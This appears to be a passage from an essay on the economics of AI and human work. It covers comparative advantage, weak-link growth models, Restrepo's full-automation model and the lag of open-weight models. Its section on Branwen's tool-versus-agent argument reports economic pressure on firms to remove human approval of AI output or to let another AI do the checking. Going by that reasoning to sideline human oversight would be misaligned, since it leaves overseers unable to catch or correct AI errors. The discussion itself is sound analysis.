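The 52-fold gain is far larger than the 1.5 per cent gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, and much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Anthropic's program leaves plenty of room for improvement, while people had already spent about two years making the speedrun's program more efficient. Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold gain in real training.

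Anthropic's overall assessment of later models was also much more cautious. In June 2026 it judged that its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, remained well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and said that outside testing by METR supported this.

### An open-ended problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents powered by Claude worked on the larger research problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 points and the strong model 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half of the gap.

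The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in around a week. The agents proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People only chose the problem and decided how to score it.

The agents worked much longer, though, for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working 40 hours each would have worked 80. The costs were closer. The agents' computation cost about $18,000, and 80 hours of human work at $150 an hour would cost $12,000, plus whatever the people spent on chips. The experiment doesn't show how far the researchers would have got with another few weeks, which is when people should catch up if the apple-picking model is right. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

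Having a score probably also helped the agents, because they could spend hundreds of hours trying ideas and seeing how well each one did. Many research projects have no such score, so researchers have to judge which results are convincing and worth pursuing.

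## Cost, comparative advantage and weak links

An employer may gain by giving people part of the work even when an AI system is better at every part of it. But even if the team produces more than the AI system alone, the person may be neither worth hiring nor well paid.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose a firm sells market reports, each of which needs one analysis and one check. In an hour, the firm's AI system can do 100 analyses or 50 checks, and a person can do one analysis or five checks. The AI is 100 times as fast as the person at analysis but only ten times as fast at checking. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* in checking, meaning that she gives up less other work to do it. For each check, the AI gives up two analyses, while the person gives up only a fifth of an analysis.

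Working alone, the AI spends 20 minutes of each hour on analysis and 40 on checks, and finishes 33.3 reports. If the person does five checks, the AI can spend 22 minutes on analysis and 38 on checks. Together they finish 36.7 reports, a gain of 10 per cent. The economist David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trading with a partner that is worse at making everything.

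The person's five checks save the AI six minutes an hour. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs, they save it only 36 seconds and raise output from 333.3 reports an hour to 336.7. She still adds 3.3 reports an hour, but that is now a gain of only 1 per cent. If the AI needs more than 36 seconds an hour to give her work and take it back, the team produces less than the AI alone. Some of this coordination, such as preparing the files, would get faster along with the AI, but conversation would not unless the AI could do other work between her replies.

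Whether she is worth hiring depends on the price of AI time. If it costs $20 an hour, the six minutes she saves are worth $2. A firm that can rent more AI time won't pay her more than $2 for her hour, because $2 of AI time would produce the same extra reports. If the faster AI rents for the same price, the most the firm will pay her falls to 20 cents. Reports also become ten times cheaper to produce, so her hourly pay could still buy as many of them as before, but only a tenth as much food if food prices stayed the same.

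Comparative advantage therefore shows that people could still contribute something, but it does not guarantee that they could live on what they earn. In discussing the argument, Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* compares a very capable AI to a human and people to ants. The AI might still trade with people because its own time has other uses, though the metaphor also suggests that it might pay them very little.

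Comparative advantage may not even predict who does which task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who gathers data, analyses it and drafts a report. Suppose she can gather the data in 10 minutes but would need 12 minutes to check data gathered by an AI system. Considered separately, this step should go to her. But if the AI does several consecutive steps, she needs to check only the final result.

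But she has to check the finished report anyway, which takes 15 minutes (the figures are invented). If she gathers the data herself, the AI's analysis and draft are right 90 per cent of the time, and she asks for another attempt whenever they are wrong, her checks take 16.7 minutes on average. Gathering the data takes her another 10 minutes, for a total of 26.7. If the AI also gathers the data, and gets that right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 81 per cent of the time and she spends an average of 18.5 minutes, all of it on checks. The AI should therefore gather the data, although she is better at it.

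Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this in data on how people use AI at work. AI was more likely to do a given type of step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps. But a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the occupations may differ in other ways that affect the use of AI.

### Weak links

The case for lasting human value is much stronger if there is something essential that machines can't do. In a 2017 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considered what would happen if AI replaced people in producing ideas. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they concluded that this could in principle lead to unlimited growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back.

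Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such limits "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix extremely fast, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones notes that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. He expects AI to be perhaps the most transformative technology of the modern era, but thinks growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes his argument as a reason to expect little extra growth in the medium term.

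A task that is a weak link can also raise the value of the people who do it. The economist Michael Kremer published a model of work with weak links in 1993, naming it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat, which isn't good enough. In such models, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, like the chances of success in the ten-step job described earlier.

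Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. Suppose she divides eight hours equally between four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If a machine does one task with a quality of 2, she can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to about 38, even though the machine does its task no better than she did.

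The table shows how good a machine must be before handing it one more task raises the total.

| Tasks she still does | Hours she spends on each | Machine quality needed to take one more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | above 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | above 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | above 2 |
| 1 | 8 | above 8 |

A fairly poor machine is good enough for the first task. To improve on the worker at her last task, a machine must outperform a person who spends the whole day on it. An employer might still accept a somewhat worse machine, because automating her only remaining task also saves her wage.

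Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income. They also warn that measures that add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people lose their work. But even if the remaining task becomes more valuable, competition may hold wages down if many people can do it.

### How tightly weak links limit growth

For a whole economy, the answer depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the formula

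*Y* = (sum of *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of each task and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. If σ is below 1, making some tasks unlimited raises total output only to a finite level, which depends on the others.

Under the formula, if a group of tasks now accounts for a share *s* of the economy's costs, unlimited output of those tasks multiplies total output by (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)), provided the output of every other task stays the same.

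| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 16 times | 512 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives an example matching the top left of the table. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy, so unlimited software would make people only about 2 per cent richer. The example is persuasive for software as firms use it now. It is less informative about an AI that could do half of all work, because small differences in σ would then change the result enormously. The estimates of σ also come from ordinary changes in the mix of labour and machines, and Davidson objected to applying them to AI research for that reason. People freed from the automated tasks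 could also move to the remaining tasks and increase the output of those.

Jones and Tonetti based their predictions on American economic history. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers on individual tasks. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have missed out on 87 per cent of its productivity growth by 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little, because the tasks people still did would have held back the rest.

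They then simulated two futures. If automation continues as it has across the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. That explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a preliminary version, and Jones and Tonetti got its history of which tasks firms automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

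Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation in these simulations. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 per cent because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Past automation is reasonable evidence about machines that each do a few tasks, but weak evidence about how quickly a general-purpose AI could learn the remaining tasks.

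### When machines can do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead asks what happens once machines can do every task. He assumes that AI systems can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with some finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing without limit.

He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. His possible examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

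The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose people do one bottleneck task and machines do everything else. As computation grows, machines produce ever more, while the human task stays almost fixed.
2. More of that task then becomes extremely valuable, so at some point it pays to use computation for it, however inefficient the machines are.
3. From then on, a person who does the task saves a fixed amount of computation. Her work is worth what that computation could have produced elsewhere.
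4. Computation keeps growing and the human contribution does not, so the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

Ricardo's principle does not prevent this. In his original example at least one of the two countries specialises, but a country large enough to need more than its small partner can supply will make both goods. Total output in the model approaches

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

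when all work is a bottleneck. *Q* is the supply of computation, *H* is the computation needed to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computation. Before full automation, people and machines multiply each other's output. Afterwards they simply add to each other, so people no longer hold machines back or make them more productive.

Restrepo roughly estimates the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and the possible long-run computing capacity at 10⁵⁴. At that long-run capacity, human work would be a negligible part of the total. But on the same figures, the brains of eight billion people now have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers, and computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match that. Brain capacity is a poor measure of the computation a particular job needs,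 as the ten-dollar calculator shows, so the crossover could come much earlier for some jobs than for others.

Workers' share of income can fall without their pay falling. In Restrepo's model, computation never becomes free, because there is always another use for it, so wages stay above zero. He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave and produce things in the old way, and the economy would gain. The proof fails if the group also needs scarce land or energy and has to bid against AI companies for it. Restrepo shows that the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

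Individual workers' wages could change much more abruptly than total wages. If a lack of algorithms holds automation back, people with a skill that machines still lack may earn a large premium for a time. Their wages then drop suddenly when someone finds an algorithm for their last remaining task. If the supply of computation holds automation back instead, Restrepo expects a gradual change.

Output and pay also diverge in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), where automation that improves with data leads to explosive growth but stagnant wages in the long run. Earlier papers by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and by Philip Trammell and Korinek, raised the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

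In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income approaches zero in the long run even if algorithmic progress is slower. Diminishing returns to research do slow economic growth. When AI systems also do scientific research, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computation, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computation grew by 20 per cent a year, the economy would grow by 40 per cent a year with a β of 1, and by about 26 per cent with the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy.

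### The assumption that separates the two cases

Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines take over the last weak links, and Restrepo agrees that people matter greatly until then. They disagree about whether machines will eventually be able to do every essential task at a finite cost. The market-report example shows why the answer matters. In the table, the AI can always do 100 analyses an hour and costs $20 an hour, and only its checking speed varies.

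| Checks the AI can do in an hour | Reports by the AI alone | Reports with the person | AI time her hour replaces | Most a firm would pay her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | no amount is enough | almost the full value of five reports |
| 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 5 hours | $100 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 6 minutes | $2 |

An AI that can do only one check an hour is far worse at checking than the person, but it still limits her pay because the firm could run five copies of it instead of employing her. This limit falls if AI time becomes cheaper relative to the things she buys. If the AI can't check at all, making it a thousand times faster at analysis doesn't produce more reports or reduce her value.

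*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the same point formally. If at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any finite cost, human work persists however much computation is available. If computation is limited, human work can also persist when automation is possible but very expensive.

No experiment can establish that machines will never do a task. A task that looks like a permanent weak link may only be one that nobody has yet had enough reason to automate, and the large premium it earns gives developers that reason. Restrepo's first assumption is therefore more plausible in the long run than over the next decade or two. Jones mainly has that shorter period in mind, so his argument conflicts less with Restrepo's than it appears to.

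### The cost of waiting for people

Even if a person still does something better than a machine, the delay from waiting for her may outweigh the benefit of her contribution. Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which compares "tool" AIs, whose answers people review and act on, with "agent" AIs, which act for themselves.

He relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the whole, as in the earlier example of a two-part training process. If a person causes half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

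The delay from human approval matters more as the machine gets faster. Suppose an AI takes 59 minutes to produce a design and a person approves it in one minute. Removing her would save less than 2 per cent of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it produces the design in 35 seconds, and her approval takes up 63 per cent of the total time. Removing her would then make the process 2.7 times as fast. A firm racing its competitors might remove her even if the designs became slightly worse.

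Branwen adds that people lose the skill to check a machine as they come to depend on it, so they contribute less and waiting for them becomes a greater disadvantage. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns faster. An agent can always act as a tool by only giving advice, so in his view it can never do worse than a tool. This is true of an ideal agent that knows when to only give advice, but real agents may lack that judgement.

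The argument is strongest where being first decides the result, as in high-speed trading or air combat. It is weaker where jobs can wait in a queue. If an AI can work on other designs while one waits for approval, the delay barely reduces its output, unless designs arrive faster than people can approve them. A minute's delay also hardly matters when a bridge takes three years to build.

If AI produces work faster than people can check it, human checking becomes the weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of checking, rather than the cost of automation, will limit growth. That could make skilled checkers very valuable, but it also gives firms a strong reason to check less or to have another AI do the checking. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

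### A team with an older AI

In the examples so far, the team has had the same AI as the system working alone. How much a team loses by having an older AI depends on how far behind that AI is and how fast algorithms improve.

Some developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, while others keep their models closed and sell access. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a team whose algorithms are four months behind would need 3^(4/12), or 1.44, times as much computation to match the leader. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the team would need 1.14 times as much. The table includes a longer lag and the tenfold rate from the upper part of the published range.

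| Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Advantage from a 4-month lag | Advantage from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.14 times | 1.27 times |
| 3-fold | 1.44 times | 1.90 times |
| 10-fold | 2.15 times | 3.83 times |

Slower progress therefore helps a team with an older AI, as long as its lag in months stays the same. But the team outperforms the newer AI only if the person adds enough to make up for the remaining gap. If the team's AI were 1.14 times slower in the market-report example, the team would produce 32.5 reports an hour, slightly fewer than the 33.3 that the newer AI produces alone. If it were 1.44 times slower, the team would produce 26.4. In the 2014 chess tournament, a four-month lag at the usual rate of engine progress would have removed more than half of the teams' small lead.

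These examples simplify by treating an advantage in training efficiency as an advantage in working speed. A firm can also make up for a small algorithmic disadvantage by buying more chips, and a large company with a slightly older AI might easily afford 44 per cent more chips.

The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in their scores. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. It also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent lags of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture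 assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

The lag also reflects all the differences between models, not just their algorithms. On average, the best closed model was 8 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If each doubling of computation adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, 8 points equal 3.4 times as much training computation. Measured in doublings, an algorithmic advantage of 1.44 times would explain only about 30 per cent of that. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, they would explain about 11 per cent. More chips, better data and additional training could account for the rest.

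A team's lag may be quite different from the lag of open models. A team that pays for a closed model can use the same system as a competitor that runs it without people, so its lag is zero. A company competing with an AI developer may be further behind than the figures suggest if the developer keeps its best model for itself.

### Work that people keep for other reasons

Some work stays with people, however well an AI could do it, because it matters who does it. A law may require a human juror or a licensed engineer's signature. A hospital may want a doctor who can take responsibility for a diagnosis, because the hospital would otherwise be liable for the AI's mistakes. Where a law requires a person, how well an AI performs on its own matters mainly as an argument for changing the law.

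Legal protection can preserve a job without preserving much of the work. If the law requires an engineer to approve what an AI produces, an engineer who signs everything complies but contributes little beyond taking responsibility for errors. A firm may also move the work to a country without such a law.

A preference for humans is harder to overcome by improving the machine. Restrepo considers the view that a therapist's "human touch" is irreplaceable, and replies that enough computation could make up for it. He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any time. Many patients might well choose it, especially if they mainly want to get better. His argument is weaker when customers specifically want a person, as when people watch human chess champions even though the engine on a phone would beat them.

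If customers will accept only a person, no amount of computation can do the job, and automation no longer limits wages. Pay then depends on how much customers want to spend and how many people offer the service. A few famous performers could become very rich while most people who want to perform earn little. Restrepo expects people to keep work such as hospitality, live performance and entertainment, but in his model this is partly because the economy can grow without more of it.
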